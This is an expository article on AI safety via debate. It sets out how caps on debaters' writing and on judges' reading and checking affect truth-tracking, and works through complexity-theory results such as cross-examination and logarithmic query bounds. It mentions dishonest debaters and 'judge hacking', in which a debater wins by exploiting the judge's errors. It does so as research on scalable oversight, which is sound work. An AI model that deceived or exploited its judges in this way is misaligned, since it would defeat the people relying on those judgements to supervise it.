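# Communication limits in AI debate: what a judge can learn when messages are capped

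## What a debate is and which parts of it can be limited

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a weaker judge (a person, or a model standing in for one) decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because training from human ratings fails once the raters can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. In practice, the debaters can write only a limited amount, and the judge can read and check only a limited amount of it. How a limit affects the judge's chance of reaching the truth depends on whether it caps what the debaters write, what the judge reads, or what the judge checks.

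### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see the question and each commits to an answer. They then take turns making statements until they reach a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Training consists of many such games. Afterwards, a user can ask the trained model a question and take its opening answer without running the debate.

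Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one of them sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures come up only if they matter to the dispute. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was then a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments and replies. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters are strong and each picks the reply that most damages the other's case.

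All this depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Theorists have looked for a truth-tracking guarantee, which is a proof that, under stated assumptions, best play leads the judge to the correct answer or to within a stated error of it.

The guarantee varies from paper to paper. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, call a debate ε-truth promoting if, in every possible world, every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone) ends in an answer no further than ε from the truth. They also define a weaker version that averages the error over possible worlds. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, fix an honest strategy for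 each side and consider how it performs against any opponent, including one with unlimited computing power. The judge must accept with probability at least *c* when the true answer is yes and at most *s* when it is no, where *c* > 1/2 > *s*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) requires every equilibrium to produce correct answers on almost all questions drawn from a given distribution, so debate may still fail on rare ones. All these guarantees concern best play, which training may not find.

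### Four limits

A writing budget caps the total length of the debaters' messages. One reason for a cap is that the judge's time is limited. If the judge is a language model, its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, is limited too. Another reason is the risk of manipulation. Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that a single short sentence could talk a person into something dangerous, so they suggest keeping each statement short enough that an attempt would need several, which gives the opponent a chance to expose it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of debate as a source of reward in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, concludes that current models and protocols lead by default to judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right, unless the designer adds measures that restrict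 the players. A cap on length is one such measure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater who keeps to the task and tells the truth can still do harm by disclosing information that nobody wanted in the transcript.

A turn limit caps how many times the debaters speak, whatever the length of each message. Turns are limited because each one requires another run of a model or another wait for a person. Ten messages of a thousand words and a thousand messages of ten words use the same writing budget, but only the second lets each debater react to hundreds of the other's moves. Irving and colleagues also propose testing whether a debate has had enough turns by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still switching sides after every new statement at the end, the debate has not worked.

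A reading budget caps how many bits of the transcript and the input the judge inspects. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest such budget that suffices for a given problem, with no cap on how much the debaters write. Human time is again the main constraint, but sometimes the size of the material is one too. If the question is about a ten-gigapixel photograph or a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters must show the judge the small part that matters. In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge sees only a few pixels of an image. A judge may also read everything but hold little of it in mind. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still decide the debate, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking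 each move against the rules and counting the score at the end. They suspect that people working this way would make more mistakes.

A checking budget caps how many claims the judge can test against evidence, human judgement or an oracle, which in the proofs is a black box that answers any query in one step. The budget is limited mostly by the cost of expertise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read an entire contract for one training label would be prohibitively expensive. Machines can stand in for the experts, and Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict the human verdict for most debates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive, while machine labels can be brittle.

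These budgets can differ greatly in size, even in ordinary cases. Suppose Alice submits a contract of 5,000 sentences with a written justification for each, and Bob replies that sentence 3,112 is wrong. The judge reads Bob's reply, the sentence and its justification, then asks a lawyer one question. The debate has taken two turns and one check, and the judge has read perhaps a hundred words, but Alice has written as much as a book. Reporting that the debate needs only a tiny budget would therefore be accurate for reading and checking but very misleading for writing. The example assumes that any fault in the contract sits in a single sentence, which may not hold for real contracts.

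Kovařík and Carey distinguish a debate's environment, which a designer generally cannot change, from its rules, which a designer can choose. The rules include the language the debaters use, the arguments they may make and the condition that ends the debate. Writing budgets and turn limits belong with the rules. Reading and checking budgets depend largely on the judge, and a designer can at best arrange the debate so that a small budget is enough.

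### What a capped transcript can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what any judge can learn from a transcript of fixed length. Let *W* be the state of the world and *T* a transcript of exactly *B* bits. The entropy *H*(*T*) measures in bits how uncertain the transcript is before anyone reads it, and *H*(*T*|*W*) measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows *W*. The information that the transcript carries about the world is the difference between them:

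*I*(*W*;*T*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T*|*W*) ≤ *H*(*T*) ≤ *B*.

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because a string of *B* bits has at most 2^*B* possible values. Weinstein (2015) states in *Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (Survey)* that one bit of communication can never reveal more than one bit of information. His lemma concerns what two communicating parties learn about each other's inputs. The judge of a debate is closer to what he calls an external observer, and the derivation above gives the same bound for that case. The bound also applies to the reading budget, since a judge who inspects only *r* bits learns at most *r* bits, however long the transcript is.

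The bound is loose in practice. A language model that chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most about 16.6 bits per token, so a thousand-token transcript can convey up to about 16,600 bits. Picking one holiday destination from 1,024 takes ten bits, and answering a yes/no question takes one.

That last figure does not depend on how hard the question is. Working out whether White can force a win from a given chess position may take astronomically long, but an adviser who knows the answer, and whom the judge trusts, can give it in a single bit. Everything else the debaters write in a yes/no debate is meant to give the judge a reason to believe one of them.

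The single bit is nearly useless if the judge cannot trust the prover. *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) studies one prover of unlimited computing power trying to convince a distrustful judge. If the two exchange at most *c* bits in total, a randomised algorithm can answer the same questions without a prover, in time 2^O(*c*) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the question. There are only about 2^*c* possible conversations, so the algorithm can go through all of them, sample the judge's random choices, and estimate how often the best possible prover would succeed. If *c* is fixed, or grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the running time is polynomial, and the judge could have found the answer alone in similar time.

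The result depends on counting the bits in both directions. When only the prover's bits count, the prover can settle some apparently hard questions with one bit. Suppose the judge wants to know whether two networks are different or are two drawings of the same one. The judge secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, sends it to the prover and asks which it was. If the networks differ, the prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will be wrong half the time. The prover's answer is one bit, but the judge has to send a whole network.

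A message cap limits what the judge can learn from a yes/no debate mainly because the judge does not trust the speakers. Even if the judge trusts them, a cap is an obstacle when the answer is long, such as a hundred-page report, or when the facts are spread among the parties. For example, an honest adviser cannot choose a holiday for someone without first hearing what that person likes.

### The baseline without tight caps

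The strongest early result about debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every yes has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, much as a person can check a completed sudoku. PSPACE is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a polynomial limit on moves. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most theorists believe that the three classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Some later proofs about debate also describe a computation as a Boolean circuit,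 which is a fixed network of gates that each combine one or two bits by a rule such as AND or OR. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer the questions in P. A judge who also hears one speaker can answer those in NP, because the speaker can supply the proof. But Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson, in *On interactive proofs with a laconic prover*, give evidence that for the hardest problems in NP, an untrusted prover cannot be much briefer than the standard written proof. Two opposed debaters making polynomially many statements extend the judge's reach to all of PSPACE. By a 2018 theorem, for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play gives the right answer. Debates of this form cannot go beyond PSPACE, since a machine with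 polynomial memory can play through every possible debate one after another and work out who wins.

A debate over a long computation makes the proof concrete. Suppose a machine's complete state, including its memory, fits into *s* bits. The machine has at most 2^*s* states, so within 2^*s* steps it has either finished or begun to repeat itself. By convention, it has only one final "yes" state and stays there once it arrives. Alice claims that the machine, started on the question, reaches that state within 2^*s* steps. The judge could never run that many steps, so the debate proceeds as follows.

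1. Alice writes down the state of the machine at the halfway point.
2. Bob says which half of the computation is false: the stretch from the start to Alice's midpoint, or the stretch from there to the end.
3. Alice writes down the midpoint of the half that Bob chose, Bob chooses again, and so on until the disputed stretch is a single step.
4. The judge checks that step against the machine's rules. If it is correct Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

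If Alice is honest, both halves of her claim are true, so Bob has no false half to choose. If her opening claim is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can then choose a false half. For *s* = 100, the computation may run for about 10^30 steps, but the debate takes only 100 rounds. In each round, Alice sends a 100-bit state and Bob replies with one bit, for a total of 10,100 bits, or a little over a kilobyte.

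Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left. The judge adds and subtracts along the way, then tests whether that number is prime.

The theorem assumes very powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. Alice must know the state of the machine after 2^99 steps, which no physical computer could find by running it. The machine must also be deterministic. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the end result is extremely improbable, and Bob then has no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve every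 problem in PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their 2023 protocols to handle random steps and to let the honest debater win with a polynomial amount of computation.

The judge can read much less than the debaters write. The 2018 theorem allows the judge to read the entire transcript, but in the halving debate the judge uses almost none of what Alice writes once Bob has made his choices. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that for any problem in PSPACE, the debaters can structure the debate so that the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

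## How few bits the judge needs to read

The logarithmic result comes from *Debate is efficient with your time* by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, which limits only how much the judge reads. The judge can settle a dispute over a million-step computation by reading 23 bits if one debater writes out the whole computation and the other knows where it goes wrong.

### What the measure counts

The question is a string *x* of *n* bits, and *f*(*x*) is its correct answer, 0 or 1. Alice argues for 0 and Bob for 1, and both can see *x*. They take turns writing single bits, *a*₁, *b*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *b*ₖ, for a number of rounds *k* that the rules fix in advance. The judge *M* then looks at bits one at a time, from *x* or from the transcript, and may let each bit decide where to look next. After at most ℓ bits the judge announces 0 or 1. The rules work if the debater with the right answer can always force that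 verdict:

- when *f*(*x*) = 1: ∀*a*₁ ∃*b*₁ … ∀*a*ₖ ∃*b*ₖ such that *M*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 1
- when *f*(*x*) = 0: ∃*a*₁ ∀*b*₁ … ∃*a*ₖ ∀*b*ₖ such that *M*(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 0

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". The upper line, read from left to right, means that whatever bit Alice writes, Bob has a reply, and so on to the last round, after which the verdict is 1. The debate query complexity of *f*, or DQC(*f*), is the smallest ℓ for which such rules exist. Bits read from the question and the transcript count equally toward ℓ, and *k* has no effect on the count.

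### Cross-examination

Suppose a Boolean circuit of *m* two-input gates computes *f*, and everyone knows its wiring. Cross-examination then works as follows, with all logarithms to base 2.

1. Alice writes down a value for every gate, which takes *m* bits.
2. Bob names one gate whose value, he claims, does not follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of *m* takes log *m* bits.
3. The judge reads Bob's message and then three more bits: Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Each input is either another gate on Alice's list or a bit of the question itself.
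4. If the three bits break the gate's rule, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to the output gate and Alice has written 1 there, since she has then conceded his answer. Otherwise Alice wins.

A three-gate circuit shows why Alice cannot lie safely. The question is the four bits 1, 1, 0, 1. Gate A takes the AND of the first two bits, gate B the AND of the last two, and gate C the OR of A and B. The true values are A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, so the right answer is 1 and Alice has to defend 0. If she writes C = 0 and leaves the other values unchanged, C does not match its inputs, because 1 OR 0 is 1. If she also changes A to 0, C matches its inputs but A does not, because 1 AND 1 is 1. She cannot change the first two bits, because they are part of the question.

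The same thing happens in a circuit of any size. If Alice's output is false, at least one value on her list is false. Take the false value that comes earliest in the order of computation. Both of its inputs are true values, so the gate breaks its rule, and Bob can point to it. If Alice's output is true and she has copied the real values, no gate breaks its rule and Bob has nothing to point to. Hence

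DQC(*f*) ≤ log *m* + 3.

For the small circuit, the judge reads five bits even though the whole question contains only four, so the method saves reading only when the question is long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which the number of bits the judge reads depends on the circuit's depth, which is better for shallow circuits.

### A pointer compared with spot checks

Suppose that in a circuit of a million gates, Alice gives one early gate a false value and calculates the other 999,999 correctly from the values she has given their inputs. If the false value changes the output, her answer is wrong. Bob names the bad gate in 20 bits and the judge reads three more bits to check it, for a total of 23.

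Without Bob, the judge can only pick gates at random. Inspecting *r* different gates finds the error with probability *r*/1,000,000, so a 95% chance of finding it takes 950,000 inspections. A judge who doesn't track which gates have been inspected needs about three million. Doubling the circuit adds one bit to Bob's pointer, but doubles the number of spot checks needed without Bob. Bob still has to go through the million gates, but his time is not counted.

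*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses how much a person can verify through repeated checks when there is only one AI and no opponent. In one example, the AI proposes a timetable for a conference of ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. For the claim to be true, the timetable must meet 100 requirements. Each session has one requirement, on availability, and each of the 45 pairs of sessions has two, which ensure that no person or room is double-booked. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. If the timetable has a single conflict, each check has a one in a hundred chance of finding it.

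Zhang and colleagues assume that the organiser carries out each check correctly at least 90% of the time. The organiser then needs 332 passed checks to guarantee that the risk of accepting a bad timetable is below 5%. If only a fifth of the checks are chosen at random and the rest follow up whatever seemed suspicious in the conversation, the number rises to 1,663, because only the random checks count towards the guarantee. An organiser who made no mistakes could simply check all 100 requirements once. Mistakes can also get a good timetable rejected, since one failed check means rejection. After 332 checks at 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance that a faultless timetable is accepted is below one in a quadrillion.

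An opponent would name the two sessions that clash, which takes seven bits, and the organiser would make one check. If a person making that check is right 90% of the time, three people making it independently and deciding by majority would be right about 97% of the time.

Random checks work much better when any lie has a good chance of changing the result of each check. Zhang and colleagues also consider an AI that claims *C* is the product of two large tables of numbers, or matrices, *A* and *B*. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column of *C* to make a list *t* of zeros and ones, then compares *A*(*Bt*) with *Ct*. Even if only one entry of *C* is wrong, the coin for its column decides whether that entry counts, and at most one of the two outcomes can hide the mistake. Each check therefore catches a false product at least half the time, whatever the size of the tables, and five checks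 with new coin tosses all miss it with a probability of at most 1 in 32.

Similarly, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a single-AI protocol by Chen and colleagues that consults human judgement. It works if the final answer would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements behind it, or if the judgements follow a suitable algebraic pattern. An opposing AI is most useful in the remaining cases, where one small error determines the final answer and nothing else in the argument reveals the error.

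### From one circuit to all of PSPACE

Cross-examination can also replace the judge of another debate, a result Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the cross-examination lemma. It applies to any debate that gives the right answers, even one whose judge reads every word. Let *m* be the number of gates in a circuit that computes this judge's verdict from the question and the transcript. Alice and Bob hold the debate as before. Alice then writes the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob either points to a gate that breaks its rule or points out that the output favours him. The new judge reads log *m* + 3 bits.

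In the halving debate from the previous section, a judge who decides directly reads Bob's 100 choices and the two 100-bit states on either side of the last disputed step, or 300 bits in all. A circuit that does this job must update both ends of the disputed stretch after every choice, which takes roughly 600 gates a round, or 60,000 in total. If the machine's rules for a single step fit into a few thousand more gates, the whole circuit has fewer than 2^17. Under cross-examination, the judge therefore reads at most 20 bits instead of 300. The transcript grows from 10,100 bits to about 75,000 because Alice must also write out the judge's circuit.

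Applying the lemma a second time does not reduce the number of bits the judge needs to read. A judge who reads ℓ bits may need a circuit of about 2^ℓ gates, and for a circuit of that size the lemma gives log 2^ℓ + 3 = ℓ + 3 bits, slightly more than before.

The main theorem of the paper is that the problems with a logarithmic reading budget are exactly those in a class called PSPACE/poly:

PSPACE/poly = {*f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*)}.

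O(log *n*) stands for anything that stays below a constant multiple of log *n*. The suffix "/poly" means that the machine also receives an advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the question's length *n* but must be the same for every question of that length. The theorem needs this advice because DQC is defined separately for each length. The best rules for 1,000-bit questions may have nothing in common with those for 1,001-bit questions, and no single program has to produce both.

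Every problem in PSPACE/poly has a small reading budget. Debates of polynomial length with a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a result that Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* traces to Chandra and Stockmeyer in 1976. With advice, the same debates cover PSPACE/poly. For large enough *n*, the judge's calculation fits into a circuit of at most *n*^*c* gates for some constant *c*, so by the lemma, reading *c* log *n* + 3 bits is enough.

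For the converse, suppose the judge reads *a* log *n* bits. The judge always looks at the same place first. The second place is one of two, depending on the first bit, the third is one of four, and so on. Over all possible debates, the judge therefore looks at fewer than 2^(*a* log *n*) = *n*^*a* different places.

The debaters can skip any round in which the judge never looks at either bit. A debater's later moves may depend on what the opponent would have written in a skipped round, so the honest debater imagines a reply, say 0, and carries on. Honest play wins against every reply, so it also wins against an imaginary one. The remaining debate has polynomial length. The advice is a table of polynomial size that lists where the judge looks next after each series of bits.

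This argument also shows that the number of bits the judge reads limits how much the debaters can usefully write. If the judge reads only 20 bits, the debaters gain nothing by continuing past about a million rounds, even though the rules let them continue forever.

Most yes/no functions are outside PSPACE/poly. There are 2^(2^*n*) functions of *n* bits but only around 2^(ℓ·2^ℓ) essentially different judges who read ℓ bits, so for most functions the judge must read at least about *n* − log *n* bits, which is nearly the length of the input. Such a function has no description much shorter than the complete list of its answers, so people are unlikely to ask about one.

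### The floor, and the figure of 20

The same tree of possible places gives a lower bound. The function *f* depends on a bit of the question if flipping that bit changes the answer for at least one question. A judge who never looks at such a bit in any debate must sometimes be wrong, because two questions with opposite answers would look the same. If *f* depends on all *n* bits, the tree must therefore include all *n*, even though the judge may look at just one of them in any single debate. The tree for a judge who reads ℓ bits has at most 2^ℓ − 1 places, so ℓ must be greater than log *n*.

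For a question of a million bits, log *n* is 19.9, so the floor is 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that verifying an input of this size takes "around 20 queries", however complex the problem. But 20 is the number below which no judge can go, and what their protocol achieves depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For *n* = 1,000,000 the figures are:

| Gates in the judge's circuit | Bits the judge reads, at most | What Alice writes for the circuit |
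|---|---|---|
| *n* = 10^6 | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| *n*² = 10^12 | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| *n*³ = 10^18 | 63 | 125 petabytes |

Each further power of *n* adds about 20 bits, so the complexity of the problem has only a very weak effect on how much the judge must read, and 63 bits would still be very few. For some problems, the lower bound is nearly exact. A chain of *n* − 1 gates can compute whether a string has an even number of ones, so for a million-bit string the judge needs between 20 and 23 bits.

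For harder problems, the true number may also be close to the floor, but proving that it is much higher would be a major mathematical breakthrough. Suppose someone proved that a particular problem in NP has a DQC of at least log *n* + 6. Cross-examination needs only log *m* + 3 bits, where *m* is the size of the smallest circuit for the problem, so log *m* would have to be at least log *n* + 3, and *m* at least 8*n*. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem in NP is about 5*n* gates. Theorists expect many of these problems to need much larger circuits, but they haven't been able to prove even 8*n*. So for a problem in NP with million-bit inputs, nobody can currently show that the judge must read more than about 26 bits, though the known protocols may use several times that.

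### Judges who toss coins

Complexity theorists had already found debates in which the number of bits the judge reads does not grow with the length of the question. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) picture a voter who is too busy to follow an election debate and hears only a few randomly chosen sound bites. They prove that if the candidates use the right format, the voter can still tell with high probability who won. In their formal version, for a question of length *n*, the judge tosses O(log *n*) coins to decide where to look and reads a constant number of bits of the debate. Such debates can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

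The proof turns the problem into a game. Two players take turns setting *n* yes/no variables in a formula; Player 1 wants the formula to be true and Player 0 wants it to be false. On every turn, a player writes out a tree containing an answer to each line of play the opponent has raised so far. The judge reads each player's last tree, and the two trees share exactly one line of play. If that line is complete, the judge tests the formula on it. If it is incomplete, a player has failed to extend the game. To find out who, the judge picks one of Player 1's earlier turns at random and reads it together with the turn before it, also checking that each player's earlier tree fits inside that player's final one.

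If Player 1 is right and plays honestly, the judge never rejects. If Player 1 is wrong, the judge misses the stalling in at most *n* − 1 of the turns it might pick. With 100 variables and 2,003 rounds, that is 99 turns out of 1,000, so a judge who reads four rounds errs less than 10% of the time.

Those four rounds may still be long, so Condon and colleagues use the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem to let the judge read only a few bits of them. Under this theorem, any proof for a problem in NP can be written so that a reader who samples a constant number of bits always accepts a correct proof and has a fixed chance of rejecting a false one. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code, in which any two different messages differ in a large share of their bits. At the end, Player 1 adds one such proof for every possible outcome of the judge's coin tosses, showing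 that the judge would have accepted. A lie about a single move then corrupts a large share of the text, much as one wrong entry made half of the matrix checks fail, so random sampling can detect it. If a check misses half of all lies, ten repetitions together miss fewer than one in a thousand.

Letting the judge read fewer bits makes the transcript longer. Drucker estimates that the 1995 method makes its length at least cubic in the original size, and gives a construction whose length is nearly proportional to *s*, the size of the original judge's circuit.

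Reading only a constant number of bits seems to contradict the floor of log *n*, especially since Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a floor for randomised judges too. They show that if *f* depends on all *n* bits of the question, a judge who is wrong at most a third of the time must read at least log *n* − 3 bits in the worst case, or about 17 bits for a million-bit question.

The 1995 result by Condon and colleagues counts only the bits the judge reads from the debate, while the 2026 result also counts the bits it reads from the question. To decide whether a million-bit string contains an even number of ones, for example, the 1995 judge can read the whole string and ignore the debaters. That is zero bits by the 1995 count and a million by the 2026 count.

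The proof of the newer bound depends entirely on the question's bits. Suppose two questions differ only in bit *i* and have opposite answers, and each debater plays honestly for the question on which that debater is right. The same transcript could then arise on either question, with an honest debater on the winning side both times, so the judge can distinguish the questions only by reading bit *i*. For any given outcome of the coin tosses, a judge who reads fewer than log *n* − 3 bits has fewer than *n*/8 positions it could ever read. For at least seven-eighths of the pairs, the judge never sees the bit that differs, gives the same verdict on both questions, and is wrong on one of them. If the questions come at random from these pairs, the judge errs at least 7/16 of the time, which is more than a third.

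The papers also define a randomised judge differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the judge to match the verdict of some fixed, deterministic judge with probability at least two-thirds whenever at least one debater plays honestly for the right answer. Condon and colleagues require only that honest play wins often enough, without reference to a deterministic judge. This difference doesn't matter, because a judge who meets the 1995 definition can be repeated until the error is below a third. The newer definition then applies, with the deterministic judge defined as one who always announces the more likely verdict. The conflict between the papers disappears once both use the same rule for whether bits read from the question count.

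Which count is more useful depends on the case. If the question takes up a page and the debate runs to thousands, the judge will read the question anyway, and the 1995 count is the natural one. If the question is about an enormous photograph or a company's entire accounts, reading the input is most of the work, and letting the judge toss coins saves little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic judge needs fewer than *q* + log(2*k* + *n*) + 10 bits to do what a randomised judge can do with *q*. When the question and transcript together have a billion bits, this adds at most 40 bits to *q*.

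Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, study debates in which one side chooses its moves at random. Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verifiers for asymmetric debates*, note that a judge who reads a constant number of bits from such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE. However, the other side has to do all the encoding, and ordinary arguments are not written in error-correcting codes. A misplaced comma in a contract doesn't change the other pages, so a judge who reads only a few passages could miss it. For arguments in ordinary language, an opponent who can find the error looks like the more realistic way to keep the judge's reading short.

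### What the logarithmic bound takes for granted

As in the 2018 theorem, the model allows both debaters unlimited computing power. Cross-examining a circuit that computes *f* needs much less, since Alice and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit. But the assumption matters when finding the flaw takes a lot of work. In an example from Li and colleagues, a statement is true if the majority of 99 published papers support it, and Alice claims that 50 do. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn her claim, but Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

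The debaters also need to know exactly how the judge decides, because Bob can only point to a gate if the judge is a known circuit, and a human judge cannot supply one. A language model is in principle a very large circuit. If its verdict took 10^18 gates to compute, a second judge could confirm that the computer had followed the model's arithmetic by reading 63 bits. This would show that the verdict came from the model, but not that the verdict was right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque judges, and judges who have to consult human values, among their open problems. They also leave open whether the number of bits a judge needs to read is anything like logarithmic in debates between real language models.

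The model also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If a judge misreads one bit in a hundred, the chance of at least one error in 23 bits is about 21%. An error in Bob's pointer sends the judge to the wrong gate, where the judge will probably find nothing wrong and Alice will win. Reading the 23 bits several times would take little effort, but it helps only against random errors. It wouldn't help a judge who misunderstands the rule for some type of gate, because that judge would make the same mistake on every reading.

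Finally, Alice must write a bit for every gate, and Bob must go through them all. If Alice could write at most one gigabyte, or eight billion bits, cross-examination would be limited to circuits of eight billion gates. The judge would never have to read more than 36 bits, but the method could not handle any problem that needed a larger circuit, however much time the judge had.

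## What debaters can prove when their messages or turns are capped

If the debaters can write without limit, a judge who reads O(log *n*) bits can settle any problem in PSPACE/poly. A cap on writing appears to remove most of that power. If the debaters can write only O(log *n*) bits and the judge can read only O(log *n*) bits of the question, debate decides exactly the problems in NC¹, which are roughly those that many processors working in parallel can solve in logarithmic time.

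A dispute over a road map shows what debaters lose under a cap. The map has a million junctions joined by one-way streets, and Alice claims that one junction can be reached from another. Without a cap, she can list the whole route, which may take a million junctions at 20 bits each. If the route has a gap, Bob gives its position in 20 bits. The judge then reads the names of the two junctions there and checks the map for a street between them. The judge reads 61 bits in all, made up of Bob's 20 bits, 40 bits for the two names and one bit from the map.

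If a cap rules out 20 million bits of writing, the debaters can use the halving method instead. In each round, Alice uses 20 bits to name a midpoint and Bob uses one bit to pick a half. After 20 rounds they have written 420 bits and only one street is in dispute. The judge still reads only 61 bits: Bob's 20 picks, the names of the two junctions at the ends of that street, and one bit of the map. But the debate takes 40 turns instead of two. The total number of bits written grows with the square of log *n*, and nobody knows a method for this problem whose total grows only in proportion to log *n*.

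### Walking down a circuit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a protocol that uses very little writing when the circuit for a problem is shallow. They adapted it from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuit depth. The circuit has two-input AND and OR gates, and only the bits of the question can be negated. As before, Alice argues that the output is 0 and Bob argues that it is 1.

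1. The debate starts at the output gate.
2. At an AND gate, Alice points to an input that she says is 0. At an OR gate, Bob points to an input that he says is 1. Either move takes one bit.
3. The debate moves to the gate that supplies this input, and the debaters repeat step 2 there.
4. When they reach a bit of the question, the judge reads it. Alice wins if the value at that point is 0, and Bob wins if it is 1.

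An AND gate with the value 0 has at least one input that is 0, so if Alice is right that the output is 0, she can always point to one. If Bob then moves at an OR gate with the value 0, both of its inputs are 0, so he can't choose one that is 1. The same reasoning applies in Bob's favor when the output is 1.

In the three-gate circuit from the previous section, the question is 1, 1, 0, 1 and the output gate is an OR. Bob points to gate A, the AND of the first two bits. Alice has to point to a 0 among those two bits, but both are 1, so she loses whichever she picks. The debaters write two bits and the judge reads three, compared with five under cross-examination.

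In general the debaters write one bit per level of the circuit, and the judge reads those bits and one bit of the question:

DQC(*f*) ≤ depth + 1.

This is a poor bound for deep circuits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the two methods on a circuit with *n*² gates and depth *n*. For *n* = 4,096, the judge reads only 27 bits in cross-examination, but Alice must write about two megabytes. In the walk, the debaters write only 4,096 bits, but the judge reads all of them.

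### Turning a short debate into a formula

The walk turns a shallow circuit into a short debate. We can also turn any short debate into a shallow circuit. Suppose the debaters write *w* bits in total, and the judge reads them all along with at most *r* bits of the question. Each bit the debaters write becomes a gate whose two inputs represent how the debate continues after a 0 and after a 1. Bob's bits become OR gates because he needs only one winning option. Alice's bits become AND gates because Bob must win whichever option she picks.

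For example, suppose Bob writes one bit to choose between two pairs of question bits, Alice writes one bit to choose within the pair, and the judge reads the chosen bit. The replacement gives

(*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR (*x*₃ AND *x*₄),

which is the three-gate circuit again. The result is always a formula, meaning a circuit shaped like a tree, in which the output of each gate goes to only one place.

After *w* levels of gates the transcript is complete, and the verdict depends on at most *r* bits of the question. Each bit that the judge looks up adds at most two levels: "the bit is 1 and the verdict for 1 is yes, or the bit is 0 and the verdict for 0 is yes". If *D*(*f*) is the smallest depth of any circuit for *f*, then *D*(*f*) ≤ *w* + 2*r*, and therefore

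*w* ≥ *D*(*f*) − 2*r*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention replacing moves with gates, but they use this to show which bits of the question the judge must be able to reach, not to derive this bound on writing. When the judge reads one bit of the question, no extra levels are needed, so *w* is at least *D*(*f*), and the walk achieves this minimum.

If *w* and *r* are both O(log *n*), the formula has depth O(log *n*). NC¹ is the class of problems that have circuits of this depth with two inputs per gate. It includes adding and multiplying numbers, counting votes and evaluating a logical formula. These debates match the non-uniform version of NC¹, where, as with PSPACE/poly, no single program has to cover every length of question.

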